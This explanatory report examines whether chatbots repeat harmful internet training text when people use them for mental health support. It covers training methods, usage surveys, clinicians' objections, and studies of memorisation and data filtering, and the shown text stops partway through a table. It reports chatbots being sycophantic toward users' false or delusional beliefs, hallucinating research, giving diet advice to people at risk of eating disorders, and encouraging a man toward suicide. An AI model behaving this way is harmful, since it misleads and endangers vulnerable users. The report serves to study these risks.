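# Risks of language models repeating harmful training content in mental health support

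## How are chatbots built, and how do people use them for mental health support?

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict what text comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on language models, and many people now talk to them about their worries, low moods and sometimes crises. Much of the text these models learn from comes from the internet, which contains sound advice about mental health as well as false, stigmatising and dangerous material. Many clinicians object that a model cannot reliably tell the two apart and so may give a harmful reply, meaning one that clinicians judge likely to worsen a person's condition or safety. The strength of that objection depends partly on how the programs work and partly on who uses them and for what.

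### From internet text to a reply

A language model handles text as tokens, which are word fragments. *Evaluating the Clinical Safety of LLMs* (Shah, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a token as "much like a syllable". For any stretch of text, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. If the text so far is "I can't sleep because I keep", the model might give "thinking" 40%, "waking" 25% and "worrying" 15%, and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A reply of a few paragraphs takes several hundred of these picks.

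Pretraining, the first stage of training, sets the probabilities. The model begins as billions of adjustable numbers, or weights, with random values. The training software shows it a passage, has it predict the next token, and checks the prediction against the token that the human author actually wrote. The penalty for each token is

$$-\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the author's token and $p$ is the probability that the model gave it. A model that gave the right token a 50% chance pays about 0.7, and one that gave it 1% pays about 4.6. After each batch of text the software shifts the weights a little to bring the penalty down, and it repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nothing in the formula refers to truth or safety. A false sentence that many people write is, for this purpose, a good thing to predict.

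The training text comes from books, websites, posts, comments and many other sources, as Shah and colleagues note. It probably includes few therapy sessions. Stade, Stirman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Large language models could change the future of behavioral healthcare* that privacy and ethics make it hard to include transcripts. So a model presumably learns how people talk about distress mostly from what they publish, such as information leaflets, advice columns, memoirs and forum threads. The text isn't labelled to show which of these a clinician would endorse.

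A model fresh from pretraining only continues documents. Given a message from someone in despair, it might produce a kind answer, a cruel one, or another despairing message, since forum threads contain all of these. Post-training makes it behave like an assistant. Developers typically train the model on example conversations with good replies, then have it write many replies of its own, which people or other models score against a standard. The software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. During post-training, the model learns to decline certain requests, or to suggest a crisis line when someone mentions suicide. This process changes the likelihood of different replies by adjusting the same weights that pretraining produced, but it doesn't remove anything from the original training text.

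The operator, meaning the company that offers the chatbot to the public, usually writes instructions that the software places before the user's first message, where the user cannot see them. The operator might tell the model to act as a warm wellbeing coach, to avoid diagnosing anyone, and to give emergency contacts at any sign of danger. These instructions do not change the model's weights. They are more text for the model to continue from, which is why one model can serve as a homework tutor in one product and a wellbeing coach in another. Web pages that a chatbot looks up during a conversation are also added to the text the model continues from, so text from the internet can reach a user even if it was not in the pretraining data.

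The same question can get different answers because the software normally picks each token partly at random, in proportion to the probabilities. In the example above, it would pick "thinking" in about four runs out of ten and "worrying" in one or two, and the rest of the reply would depend on that word. Operators can reduce the randomness, but most chatbots keep some. The question's wording, earlier messages in the conversation, changed operator instructions and model updates also alter the reply. A chatbot may therefore give a harmful reply to a message only some of the time. If one reply in a hundred is harmful, a tester who sends the message once has a 99% chance of missing the problem.

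### Scripted, purpose-built and general-purpose chatbots

Chatbots for mental health are much older than language models. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, from the 1960s, spotted key words in what a person typed and turned them into open-ended questions. Some people used it for support, although Weizenbaum argued against treating mental disorders with chatbots (Diel, Torous and colleagues, *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, 2026). Woebot, a much later app for depression, was also scripted when Stade and colleagues described it in 2024. People had written all of its content, and fixed rules or decision trees selected each reply. A scripted chatbot cannot repeat text from the internet unless its writers included it, but it often fails to follow messages they did not foresee. Stade and colleagues think this is a likely reason why so many people drop out.

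The objection about training text therefore applies only where a language model writes the replies. Some purpose-built tools (chatbots designed for mental health or wellbeing) use language models this way. Youper, for instance, mixed scripted rules with generated text. Such tools usually run on a model that a larger company pretrained, with extra instructions, training or filters, so a tool with a narrow purpose may still use a model trained on a wide range of text.

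General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT are built for any task, from fixing spreadsheets to discussing a panic attack. Companion apps such as Character.AI, which offer a persona to talk to, are harder to classify, and surveys often group them with other chatbots. Most people who use chatbots for mental health support use general-purpose ones. In Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*, a poll from late 2025, 66% of people who had used a chatbot for their mental health reported using a general-purpose one, and 29% reported using a mental health platform.

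### How many people use them

The most solid figure for adults comes from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that one in ten US adults uses chatbots for emotional support. Among adults under 30, the share is one in five (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*).

Estimates for younger people differ widely. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 used chatbots for advice when feeling "sad, angry, nervous or stressed", up from 13.1% a year before. With about a thousand respondents, chance could move such a figure by two or three points either way, so the rise is probably real. But some of it may come from a change in the question. PsyPost's *One in eight US adolescents and young adults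 use AI chatbots* gives the earlier wording without "stressed", and stress is common.

In England, by contrast, researchers at the University of Oxford found that only 2.7% of secondary school and college students had used a general-purpose chatbot for mental health support in the past year. *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) reports that students chose from a list of sources of support, ranging from websites to clinical services. A 14-year-old who was sad about a falling-out with a friend and asked ChatGPT what to do would count in the American survey, but may well not think of this as mental health support, which the English survey asked about. The English students were also younger on average and answered in early 2025, before much of the growth in use. National differences seem unlikely to explain the gap, since eWeek's *33% of UK Citizens Now Use AI for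 Therapy* cites research by the Youth Endowment Fund, a British charity, that put the figure at one teenager in four.

Other recent surveys of adults found figures close to a third. They include *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues), *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts), and a study reported in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026).

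| Survey | Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | 5,119 US adults, representative panel, February 2026 | Ever using a chatbot for emotional support or advice | 10% |
| RAND | 1,009 US residents aged 12 to 21, nationally representative, November 2025 | Advice or help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
| Dolan | 24,132 students, mainly in Oxfordshire and Liverpool, February to May 2025 | Mental health support from a general-purpose chatbot in the past year | 2.7% |
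| Mental Health UK | 2,000 UK residents aged 16 and over, nationally representative, October to November 2025 | Supporting one's mental health or wellbeing, regularly or occasionally | 37% |
| Ueda and colleagues | 1,805 US adults aged 18 to 49, commercial online panel, October 2025 | Discussing or dealing with mental health concerns at least one day in a typical week | 35.2% |
| Enock and Margetts | Regular UK users of language models, published July 2026 | Personal and emotional support, including help with decisions | 31% |
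| Gawel | Adults who use generative AI, published November 2026 | Emotional support, coping advice or other help with mental health | Nearly a third |

The estimates differ partly because the surveys cover different groups. About half of US adults don't use chatbots, so Pew's 10% of adults is roughly 20% of chatbot users. That is closer to the 31% that Enock and Margetts found among regular users in Britain.

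The same problem affects the range that Diel and colleagues give in their review, 24% to 48.7% "of users". One of the surveys behind it is the Mental Health UK poll, whose 37% is a share of all adults. The top figure comes from a survey that Shah and colleagues describe more exactly, and is a share of people who both used language models and had a mental health diagnosis. The range therefore shows results from surveys of different groups, not the margin of error around one true number. Another 2026 review, which Dolan cites, found published estimates from 3% to 70% of AI users and attributed the spread to inconsistent definitions.

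Differences in wording and recruitment account for much of the remaining variation between surveys. Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* mentions a George Mason University survey in which 54% of people used AI to manage "stress, anxiety or mental health needs", a description broad enough to cover much of ordinary life. Ueda and colleagues recruited from a commercial online survey panel, and they warn against treating their sample as nationally representative. The 37% for Britain also looks high compared with a poll by the research firm Ipsos. NCPS, a British counselling body, reports that in this poll 18% of adults had sought personal advice of any kind from AI, and 9% described it as a substitute for counselling.

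Pew's figure of one in ten is the safest to use for US adults, though it dates from February 2026 and use has been growing. One in five is a fair estimate for Americans in their teens and early twenties if support for everyday upset is included.

These figures are shares of people. The share of conversations is far smaller. Anthropic classed about 0.34% of conversations with its chatbot Claude as psychotherapy or counselling, according to Shah and colleagues. The two shares can differ this much because someone who asked a chatbot for comfort once may also have sent it hundreds of messages about work.

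### Why people turn to them

Ease of access was the most common reason users in the Mental Health UK poll gave for turning to chatbots, cited by 41%. Long waits for mental health support were cited by 24%, as was discomfort about discussing their mental health with friends or family. Waits for treatment in the UK sometimes reach 18 months, according to Mental Health UK's *Artificial Intelligence and mental health*, while a chatbot is available at any hour. People with experience of mental illness gave similar reasons to the Association of Mental Health Providers, a British charity network, and added that many of the tools cost little or nothing.

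Cost matters more visibly in the United States, though the data there cover health questions in general. HealthDay's *One in four use AI for health information* (2026) reports a Gallup survey in which 27% of recent users said they did not want to pay for a doctor's visit and 14% said they could not. Stigma is harder to measure, and the closest measure in these surveys is embarrassment. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) found that 34% of US adults use chatbots for health, and that 18% of adults, more than half of those users, do so for information they are uncomfortable talking about.

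Some people use chatbots for mental health support because they prefer them, and others because they cannot get formal support. Mind's *Experts raise the alarm over rise in use of AI* (2026) reports a survey for the charity in which 60% of those who had used chatbots for their mental health did so instead of more formal support. Of that group, 31% said they preferred AI and 18% said they could not access formal support. Shorter waiting lists would presumably lead some of these users to choose formal support, but many would still use chatbots instead.

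In the English school survey, 92.1% of the students who used chatbots had also found support elsewhere, including from friends and family. Only 46.1% had used formal health or social care services, so a majority had not, much as in Mind's survey.

People who are struggling use chatbots for support more than others do. Ueda and colleagues found that the odds of weekly use were 1.71 times as high among adults with moderate to severe symptoms of depression or anxiety, after adjusting for age, income and other factors. In the study that Gawel reports, almost half of the generative AI users in severe psychological distress turned to it for help. In RAND's survey, 63% of the young Americans who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody, so no parent, friend or clinician could notice a bad reply.

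## What do clinicians object to?

Clinicians' warnings about chatbots usually contain several worries at once. The worry about training text amounts to an argument with five steps:

1. The text that language models learn from contains false, stigmatising and dangerous material about mental health.
2. Models reproduce some of that material in their replies.
3. Models cannot tell true statements from false ones, so they cannot leave the false ones out.
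4. Models cannot tell what is safe to say to the particular person who is asking.
5. People should therefore not rely on chatbots for mental health care.

Few published versions contain all five. Most assert two or three and take the rest for granted.

### Claims of fact and judgements about risk

Steps 1 to 4 are factual claims. Where a developer has released its training text, researchers can search it for harmful passages and check whether the same ideas appear in the model's replies. They can also give a model statements they know to be true or false, and ask clinicians to grade its replies to people in different situations. Step 5 is a judgement about acceptable risk. Two psychiatrists could agree that one reply in a thousand is harmful and still disagree about whether a patient should use the chatbot. They might differ over how bad the harm is, how much the other replies help, or whether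 the patient could otherwise see a therapist next week or would have to wait 18 months.

Few people would deny that some of the mental health information online is wrong, but it is much less clear how much of it reaches a model's replies. The computing researchers De Choudhury, Pendse and Kumar (2023) wrote in *Benefits and Harms of Large Language Models in Digital Mental Health* that models learn from an internet "largely devoid of fact-checking" and so "often reproduce convincing misinformation". They based this partly on a finding that models could write persuasive misinformation about COVID-19 precautions. A model that can write such text may still seldom offer it to someone who wants help, so the claim that this happens often needs separate evidence.

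The claim that models cannot tell true from false could mean that nothing inside a model differs between true and false statements, or that something does differ but the model produces the false statement anyway. The user gets the same bad reply in both cases, but developers have more information to use in correcting it if the internal difference exists.

Step 4 concerns more than truth, because a true statement can be harmful. Suppose someone with social anxiety asks whether skipping a party would make tonight easier. "Yes" is probably correct but poor advice, since avoidance tends to keep the anxiety going. De Choudhury and colleagues describe how the US National Eating Disorder Association shut down a chatbot in 2023 after it gave users diet and weight-loss advice. Magazines often print such advice, and a fact-checker might approve much of it, but it was dangerous here because the people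 reading it were likely to have eating disorders.

The argument also needs a premise that the five steps leave out, which is that bad advice is worse coming from a chatbot than from a search engine, since people have been able to read bad advice online for decades. In *Fluency without understanding*, Hassan and Ahmed (2026), two trainee psychiatrists in the English health service, argue that it is worse because users cannot spot the chatbot's errors. A programmer who gets bad code from a chatbot soon finds that it fails, whereas bad advice about a mental illness may show no visible result for months. They also cite an experiment in which people rated a chatbot as more trustworthy when it used warmer, more human wording, although its information stayed the same. A chatbot may also restate a forum post in the same calm prose that it uses for a clinical guideline, which removes the visible signs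 that the advice came from a forum.

### Who makes which claim

Charlotte Blease, a health researcher at Uppsala University, and John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, wrote in *ChatGPT and mental healthcare* (2023) that models "lack the capacity to discriminate the quality of webtext" and so treat poor content in the same way as reliable material. This fairly describes pretraining, which handles a clinical guideline and an angry forum thread alike, but it leaves out post-training, which favours some replies over others.

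Their example doesn't fit the claim very well either. They point to transcripts in which a chatbot encouraged a Belgian man to end his life. De Choudhury and colleagues report that he had been talking to it about climate change for six weeks. The replies were plainly harmful, but neither account shows that the chatbot was repeating something from its training text. It may instead have gone along with the man's own despairing reasoning.

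Lawrence, Schneider and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Opportunities and Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health* that general-purpose models risk producing inaccurate, stigmatising and harmful information because they learn largely from unrestricted text. All six authors worked at Google, which makes language models. They say developers of purpose-built models can reduce this risk with further training on selected, evidence-based material, but cannot easily eliminate it. This is presumably because most purpose-built models start out as general-purpose ones. Even the later training material may vary in quality. Psy-LLM, a model built to answer mental health questions, learned from psychology articles and psychologists' answers, but also from social media.

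Lawrence and colleagues also rate the risk of output that is inaccurate or iatrogenic (harmful as a result of the treatment itself) as medium when a model explains mental health topics, and as higher when it assesses or treats someone. The objection is therefore weaker when a user asks what a panic attack is than when the user asks what to do about their own. In one study they review, physicians rated the clinical accuracy of ChatGPT's answers about postpartum depression at 3.93 out of 4. A model that drew on good and bad text indiscriminately would be unlikely to score so well unless its training data contained far more good text than bad on postpartum depression, which may be the case.

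The most prominent version of the objection appears in the American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025). The association, the main professional body for US psychologists, warns that many chatbots learn from "vast, unvetted internet data" and not from clinically validated information, and that their replies "might perpetuate biases and misinformation" from that data. It says only that this might happen, but in the same passage it states flatly that chatbots are not competent to give mental health advice. The association also says that most developers keep their training data private, which prevents systematic evaluation. Outsiders therefore can't check how much vetting a developer has done, and for the most popular chatbots step 1 rests on what people know about the internet in general.

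Torous made a more specific claim to a US House subcommittee in November 2025. *Written Statement of John Torous MD MBI* (Torous, 2025) reports that Reddit, a site of user-run forums, is the most common source of training text for many mental health AI tools. The claim, based on a review of published research on such tools, doesn't cover what share of ChatGPT's training text comes from Reddit or how much of the Reddit text is harmful.

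NHS England, which leads the public health service in England, objects on other grounds. *NHS urges young people not to use ‘harmful’ AI chatbots as therapist* (Watling, 2025) quotes its national mental health director, Claire Murdoch, who called chatbots' information "hit and miss" and said people should not rely on it for mental health advice. *NHS boss issues warning over 'danger' of using AI chatbots* (Paul) reports more detailed remarks made that December by Adrian James, NHS England's national medical director for mental health. James said that most chatbots have no access to a person's mental health history, miss nuances in serious situations and "can give completely wrong advice". He was most worried about people who are losing touch with reality, because chatbots tend to agree with them. Neither official mentioned training text in these remarks. Much of their case concerns step 4,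 and part of it concerns missing information rather than a lack of ability. A psychiatrist given only the same few typed lines would also be guessing, though a good one would ask questions before advising.

Therapists who see the effects second-hand describe similar problems. *Therapists warn of dangers as children turn to AI* reports a survey by the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy (BACP) in which 19% of therapists said children had received harmful mental health advice from AI. The examples include encouraging children to self-diagnose, supporting avoidance, and automatically approving of whatever the child felt, most of which a check for false statements would miss.

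### Clinicians who see promise

Torous is hopeful as well as critical, and told the subcommittee in the same testimony that AI could become a powerful tool for mental health with the right research and regulation, although no well-designed, replicated study had yet shown that a chatbot marketed for mental health meaningfully improves clinical outcomes. A month later, Torous and Cipriani argued in *A Paradigm Shift in Progress* that nobody should expect a chatbot without mental health training to get every case right. They doubted that any clinician is perfect either, and expected error rates to fall. Their argument is about how often models make mistakes, and whether they do so more often than people, which is quite different from the 2023 claim that models lack the capacity to judge what they have read. Torous and Cipriani also caution that while training data stay secret, a high test score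 may reflect pattern matching more than real ability.

The Society for Digital Mental Health points out a weakness in the comparison with human error. A therapist with a bad habit affects one caseload, whereas a flaw in a popular model can affect all its users in much the same way. The society therefore wants purpose-built tools to meet higher standards of evidence. Its paper, *Responsible Integration of Generative AI and Large Language Models in Mental Health* (2026), draws on consultations with clinicians, patient organisations, developers and others, in which fifteen common beliefs about AI in mental health care were collected and classified as supported, unsupported or context dependent. The paper reports the themes but not how each belief was classified, so readers can't see how close calls were decided. One theme is that a confident tone doesn't indicate clinical reliability, and another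 is that general-purpose models lack clinical validation and may give harmful guidance. The society still expects well-designed tools to help meet demand that services cannot.

Psychologists in the United States also have mixed views. The American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* reports an April 2026 survey of 1,242 psychologists. About 93% had concerns about certain patients using chatbots, while 54% were comfortable with some patients doing so, so many evidently think the risk depends on the patient. Two in five were optimistic that chatbots will be able to help when no professional is available. Only about 6% of those invited completed the survey, so people with strong views may be overrepresented. The association's chief executive, Arthur Evans, told Scientific American that psychologists are not opposed to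 building on the technology, but that nothing on the market yet has the expertise and safety it would need.

With the survey, the association published a guide for the public. It advises users to check mental health information with a practitioner, to ask chatbots for strategies that research supports, and to prompt them to challenge the user's thinking. Asking for research-backed strategies is hard to reconcile with the strict form of step 3, because it would achieve little if a model treated good and bad text alike. It makes sense only if a model can at least sometimes draw on better material when asked for it. Checking with a practitioner helps when the model doesn't. eMHIC's *APA Releases Practical Guide for Using AI Safely in Mental Health*, a summary by an international network for digital mental health, lists which uses the guide accepts and which it advises against.

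| Source | Uses it accepts | Uses it advises against |
|---|---|---|
| Blease and Torous | Drafting notes and suggesting possible diagnoses, with a clinician overseeing | Replacing clinical judgement or human contact |
| Lawrence and colleagues | Tasks on which tests have shown that the model performs well | Tasks beyond its proven competence |
| NHS England, as reported by Watling | Digital tools with proof of clinical safety and effectiveness | AI chatbots as a substitute for therapy |
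| American Psychological Association's guide, as summarised by eMHIC | Organising thoughts, exploring coping strategies, preparing for appointments | Diagnosis, major life decisions, support in a crisis |
| Society for Digital Mental Health | Interim support, practice between sessions, triage and paperwork | Use in care without clinical validation and human oversight |
| Hassan and Ahmed | Transcription, translation and summaries, under supervision | Clinical judgement and unsupervised advice |

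Lawrence and colleagues would let a model deliver treatment under human oversight once it had passed the right tests, while Hassan and Ahmed would for now limit models to language tasks that a clinician checks. Both groups accept that models produce false and harmful text and that nobody has fully fixed this, and they disagree mostly about step 5.

Clinicians' enthusiasm for AI can also be about uses other than chatbots for patients. In the American Psychiatric Association's *Survey of APA Members Reveals Optimism, Concern About Use of AI* (2026), many psychiatrists who use AI in their practice were optimistic about it, but the most common use was taking clinical notes, at 26%.

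### Worries that cleaner training text would not remove

Misinformation is only one of practitioners' concerns. *Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%* (Newton, 2026) reports a British Psychological Society poll of 197 psychologists, counsellors and psychotherapists, in which 88% worried about the lack of clinical oversight, 87% about inaccurate information and 80% about over-reliance. Only seven in ten said they were concerned about clients' use overall, so the higher figures may come from a narrower group of respondents. In the American survey, the most widely shared worry, at 97%, was that chatbots may inadvertently reinforce negative behaviour or delusional beliefs, though the word "may" makes that statement easy to agree with.

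Some of these worries concern hallucination, which has little to do with bad text on the internet. A model hallucinates when it states a falsehood as fact, such as by citing a study that doesn't exist. It could do this even if every sentence it had learned from were true, because it can combine true fragments into a plausible falsehood. Blease and Torous therefore list hallucination as a separate source of harm.

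Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong or at risk, is another separate cause. The American Psychological Association attributes it to training that makes chatbots agreeable and to designs that keep people engaged. The false belief can come from the user. If a man says his neighbours are sending him coded messages, a chatbot can agree without having been trained on anything about them. Mitch Prinstein, the association's senior science adviser, told Scientific American that therapy "naturally involves gentle friction", which an agreeable chatbot does not provide. Hallucination and sycophancy both affect whether models can tell true from false and safe from harmful, so they belong with steps 3 and 4. But a developer who deleted every dangerous page from the training text would still have to deal with both.

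Another objection is that chatbots lack empathy. De Choudhury and colleagues argue that therapists draw on their own emotional lives and read tone, posture and pauses, while a chatbot cannot form a genuine emotional connection. However, Blease and Torous describe a study of 195 health questions from a Reddit forum in which physicians who didn't know who wrote each answer rated ChatGPT's replies as far more empathic than doctors' replies. That finding doesn't settle whether a person can have a therapeutic relationship with a program. The Society for Digital Mental Health also warns that a warm tone can make patients more likely to accept a mistake.

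Privacy risks have even less to do with a chatbot's training data. They depend on how a company stores conversations and on its contracts and legal duties. Lawrence and colleagues treat confidentiality and informed consent as separate risks, and the American Psychological Association warns that companies record what users disclose, which exposes that information to breaches and commercial profiling. A chatbot could give sound advice about a relapse into drinking, and its company could still lose the conversation in a data breach.

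## Does harmful text in the training data come back in a model's replies?

A harmful reply may repeat a passage from the training text almost word for word, or it may express an attitude the model learned from thousands of texts. But a model can also produce a harmful reply without any harmful text in its training data, by hallucinating or by agreeing with something harmful the user wrote. Step 2 of the objection, that models reproduce some of the harmful material they learned from, can therefore explain only some harmful replies.

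### One reply with four possible causes

Suppose a student tells a general-purpose chatbot that she has been eating much less and feels proud of it. She says her flatmate is worried, but that it can't be an eating disorder because she isn't underweight. She asks how to stay motivated. The chatbot replies that at her weight there is nothing to worry about, that research supports this, and that she should trust herself over her flatmate. This is wrong, because people of any weight can have an eating disorder, and dangerous, because it encourages her to ignore the one person who has noticed a problem.

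The chatbot might be repeating a post. If users of a dieting forum had copied the same few sentences to dozens of websites, each copy in the pretraining data would have made the model slightly more likely to produce that exact wording after a message like hers.

A reply might also express a common attitude in sentences that nobody has written before. Adverts, magazines and everyday conversation often treat eating less as an achievement, and many people believe that only very thin people have eating disorders. A model that predicts such text well can produce the same attitudes. Deleting even a hundred sources from the training data would make little difference, because the attitudes appear in so many others.

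The claim about research may be a hallucination. In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) report that an older version of ChatGPT falsely stated that Lemley, a law professor, was liable for misappropriating trade secrets. The model probably made this error because he had written academic articles about trade secrets, which linked his name to the subject. They add that such false reports often include invented quotations from reputable sources, so the reports read just like true ones.

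Models recall references less accurately when a subject is rare in their training text. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, tested 38 models on more than 8,900 scholarly references and found that accuracy followed an S-shaped curve, roughly

$$\text{recall} = \sigma(a + b\log N + c\log f), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $N$ is the size of the model, $f$ is how much of the training text concerns the topic, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants that the researchers fit to the data. Size and topic frequency alone explained 60% of the variation across 16 models from four families. If the pattern holds for mental health, a reference about depression should be more reliable than one about a rarely studied disorder. It also means that a developer who deleted most text about eating disorders, good and bad, might end up with a model that invents more about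 them.

Finally, the chatbot may have been agreeing with a false belief that the student supplied. Both pretraining and post-training can make a model sycophantic. People who answer a forum post often share its assumptions, so after pretraining an agreeable answer is often the more probable continuation. Post-training adds to this if the people or models that score the replies tend to give higher scores to agreement and reassurance. The effect may also build up over a long conversation, since each agreeable reply becomes part of the text that the model continues from.

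The student would see the same words on her screen in all four cases, so a transcript alone cannot show what caused the reply. If the developer had published the training text, an investigator could search it for the reply. The investigator could also look up the supposed research to see whether it exists. To test for sycophancy, the investigator could resend the message with the beliefs swapped, so that the student suspects an eating disorder and her flatmate says she is fine, and see whether the chatbot changes sides. An absorbed attitude is the hardest cause to establish, because the only direct test is to retrain the model without the texts that express it. Causes can also combine, as when a model agrees with the user by repeating a memorised phrase.

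### How much harmful text do training sets contain?

The text used to train popular chatbots is mostly secret, but researchers can examine large public collections of web pages that many developers use. Henderson and colleagues report that one of these collections, C4, includes material from a website that encourages self-harm.

A single website is weak evidence of how common such material is. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) used the language model GPT-4o to label three million pages from Common Crawl, a largely unfiltered copy of much of the web, and from C4 and FineWeb, which had already been through some filtering. The labels separated pages that promote harm from pages that discuss the same subject responsibly, such as clinical guidelines and recovery programmes. The shares for self-inflicted harm, which includes suicide, eating disorders and substance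 abuse, were as follows.

| Collection | Pages that promote self-inflicted harm | Pages that discuss it responsibly |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| C4 | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| FineWeb | 1.6% | 1.3% |

Extreme dieting and suicidal ideation accounted for 91% of the harmful pages in this category. FineWeb has more of both kinds of page than Common Crawl, possibly because its filters remove shopping sites and so leave a larger share of articles and discussion.

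These shares are probably too high. To check GPT-4o's labels, experts labelled 491 pages by hand, but only 12 of those promoted self-inflicted harm. The reported accuracy implies that GPT-4o caught ten of the 12 and wrongly flagged about seven others. If it made errors at the same rate on the three million pages, the true shares would be about 0.6%, 0.3% and 1.1%. They could be lower still, because harmful pages are rarer on the ordinary web than in the experts' sample, so false alarms could make up a larger share of the pages flagged. Even so, 0.3% of a hundred million pages is 300,000 pages. Step 1 of the objection, that the training text contains dangerous material about mental health, is right.

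A forum post about mental illness isn't necessarily harmful. Torous testified that Reddit was the most common source of training text for many mental health AI tools. In an early example, *MentalBERT*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2021) collected 13,671,785 sentences from seven Reddit communities, including ones for depression, anxiety, bipolar disorder and suicidal thoughts. They used the sentences to further train two existing models, BERT and RoBERTa, which fill in missing words and don't hold conversations. The resulting models sorted posts by signs of mental disorder, usually a little better than the originals. On one set of posts about depression, RoBERTa's score rose from 66.1 to 69.7 out of 100.

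MentalBERT gave no advice, harmful or otherwise, but the result suggests that forum text helps a model recognise how people describe distress, which a chatbot also needs to do. Someone who writes "I'm just so tired of everything" may be exhausted or suicidal, and clinical guidelines contain few sentences like it. The forum threads may also contain replies that a clinician would find alarming, but Ji and colleagues did not report how many threads did.

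### How often do models recite their training text?

The usual test for memorised text is to give a model the opening of a training document and see whether it continues with the original text. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026), for example, counts a passage as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, produces the next 32 exactly. Such tests show what someone can extract from a model on purpose, but people asking for help don't normally begin with a passage from the training data, such as part of an old forum post.

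Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, compared deliberate extraction with more ordinary use. They tested three models with fully published pretraining text and searched that text for every passage the models produced. A long match was a run of at least 50 tokens, or very roughly 35 to 40 words, that also appeared in the training text. Long matches occurred in 0.4% to 0.9% of outputs when the prompts were everyday sentences by volunteers, 1.4% to 2.8% when they were new sentences that resembled the training text, and 9.0% to 13.6% when they were the openings of actual training documents.

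Most of the long matches were also harmless. Everyday sentences led into Bible passages, reading exercises or repetitive loops. If harmful mental health pages made up 1% of what the models recited, which is about their share of the web, fewer than one output in ten thousand would recite such a page. The rate would presumably be higher for messages about dieting or despair, because a model tends to continue with text on the same subject. Repeated attempts also make a long match more likely. When the researchers ran each everyday sentence ten times, 3.3% to 7.2% produced at least one.

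These figures come from models that had only been pretrained, and Barmina and colleagues warn that post-training could raise or lower them. Their search also misses paraphrases, so if the chatbot had reworded a forum post for the student by changing a word or two in every sentence, they would have counted no match. The results make word-for-word recall an unlikely explanation for most harmful replies, but they don't show how often a model passes on the substance of a harmful page.

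Repetition has the best-established effect on recall. Henderson and colleagues note that models are more likely to reproduce a passage word for word if it appears often in the training text. The long matches that Barmina and colleagues found had typically appeared there several times, and in some cases more than a hundred times. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how language models work, models can also piece a memory together from passages that only partly overlap, and they memorise simple, predictable text more easily. A short slogan that dieting forums repeat with small variations is therefore more likely to be recalled than one person's long account of an illness.

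Larger models recall more of their training text. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026), a model with three billion parameters recited more than one with one billion, and recall was strongest near the beginning of repeated passages. When a model sees a text during training and what type of question it is later asked may also matter. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) cites evidence that models are more likely to memorise text from late in training and that they rely on memory more for factual questions than for reasoning, although its own experiments also found clear signs of memorised text in reasoning tasks.

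Developers can prevent most word-for-word recall without deleting any training text. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open model trained with selected tokens left out of the training loss, so that it never learned an unbroken passage. The paper reports no measurable recall of test passages from old books, even those planted in the training text as many as 128 times. This method is useful for copyright and privacy, but it probably does little for the student, since a model can learn that people admire weight loss without memorising any sentence that says so.

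Attitudes a model has absorbed are harder to count than passages it recites, but one experiment gives some idea of how they show up in its output. Mendu and colleagues gave the openings of more than 10,000 web passages to six models that had been pretrained but not post-trained, and had GPT-4o label the results. In the category of self-inflicted harm, harmless openings led to harmful text about 2.5% of the time, and harmful openings did so 72% of the time. The second figure is inflated because GPT-4o labelled each opening together with its continuation, and because the researchers cut the passages at points likely to bring out harmful text. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that someone who writes in the style of a harmful forum is likely to get an answer in the same style from a model that has not been post-trained.

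### Training the same model with and without the text

If harmful training text causes harmful replies, a model trained without it should give fewer of them. Researchers can test this by training several copies of a model that differ only in their training text. The same experiment shows whether deleting the text would work as a remedy.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested this with a small model, Olmo-1B. They kept the amount of relatively clean text from C4 fixed and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, raising the share of 4chan text in steps from zero to 25%. An automatic rating tool scored the models' output for toxicity from 0 to 100. Adding 4chan text made the output more toxic. Without further treatment, the model trained with 10% 4chan text scored 49.5 on a standard set of prompts, compared with 41.4 for the model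 trained without any.

The order reversed once the researchers tried to reduce the models' toxic output. One method was steering, in which they located a pattern in each model's internal activity that differed between toxic and harmless text, then shifted the activity away from the toxic side while the model was writing. They also tried a written instruction to be respectful, training on example replies, and preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies.

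| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity, clean text only | Toxicity, with 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Written instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example replies | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

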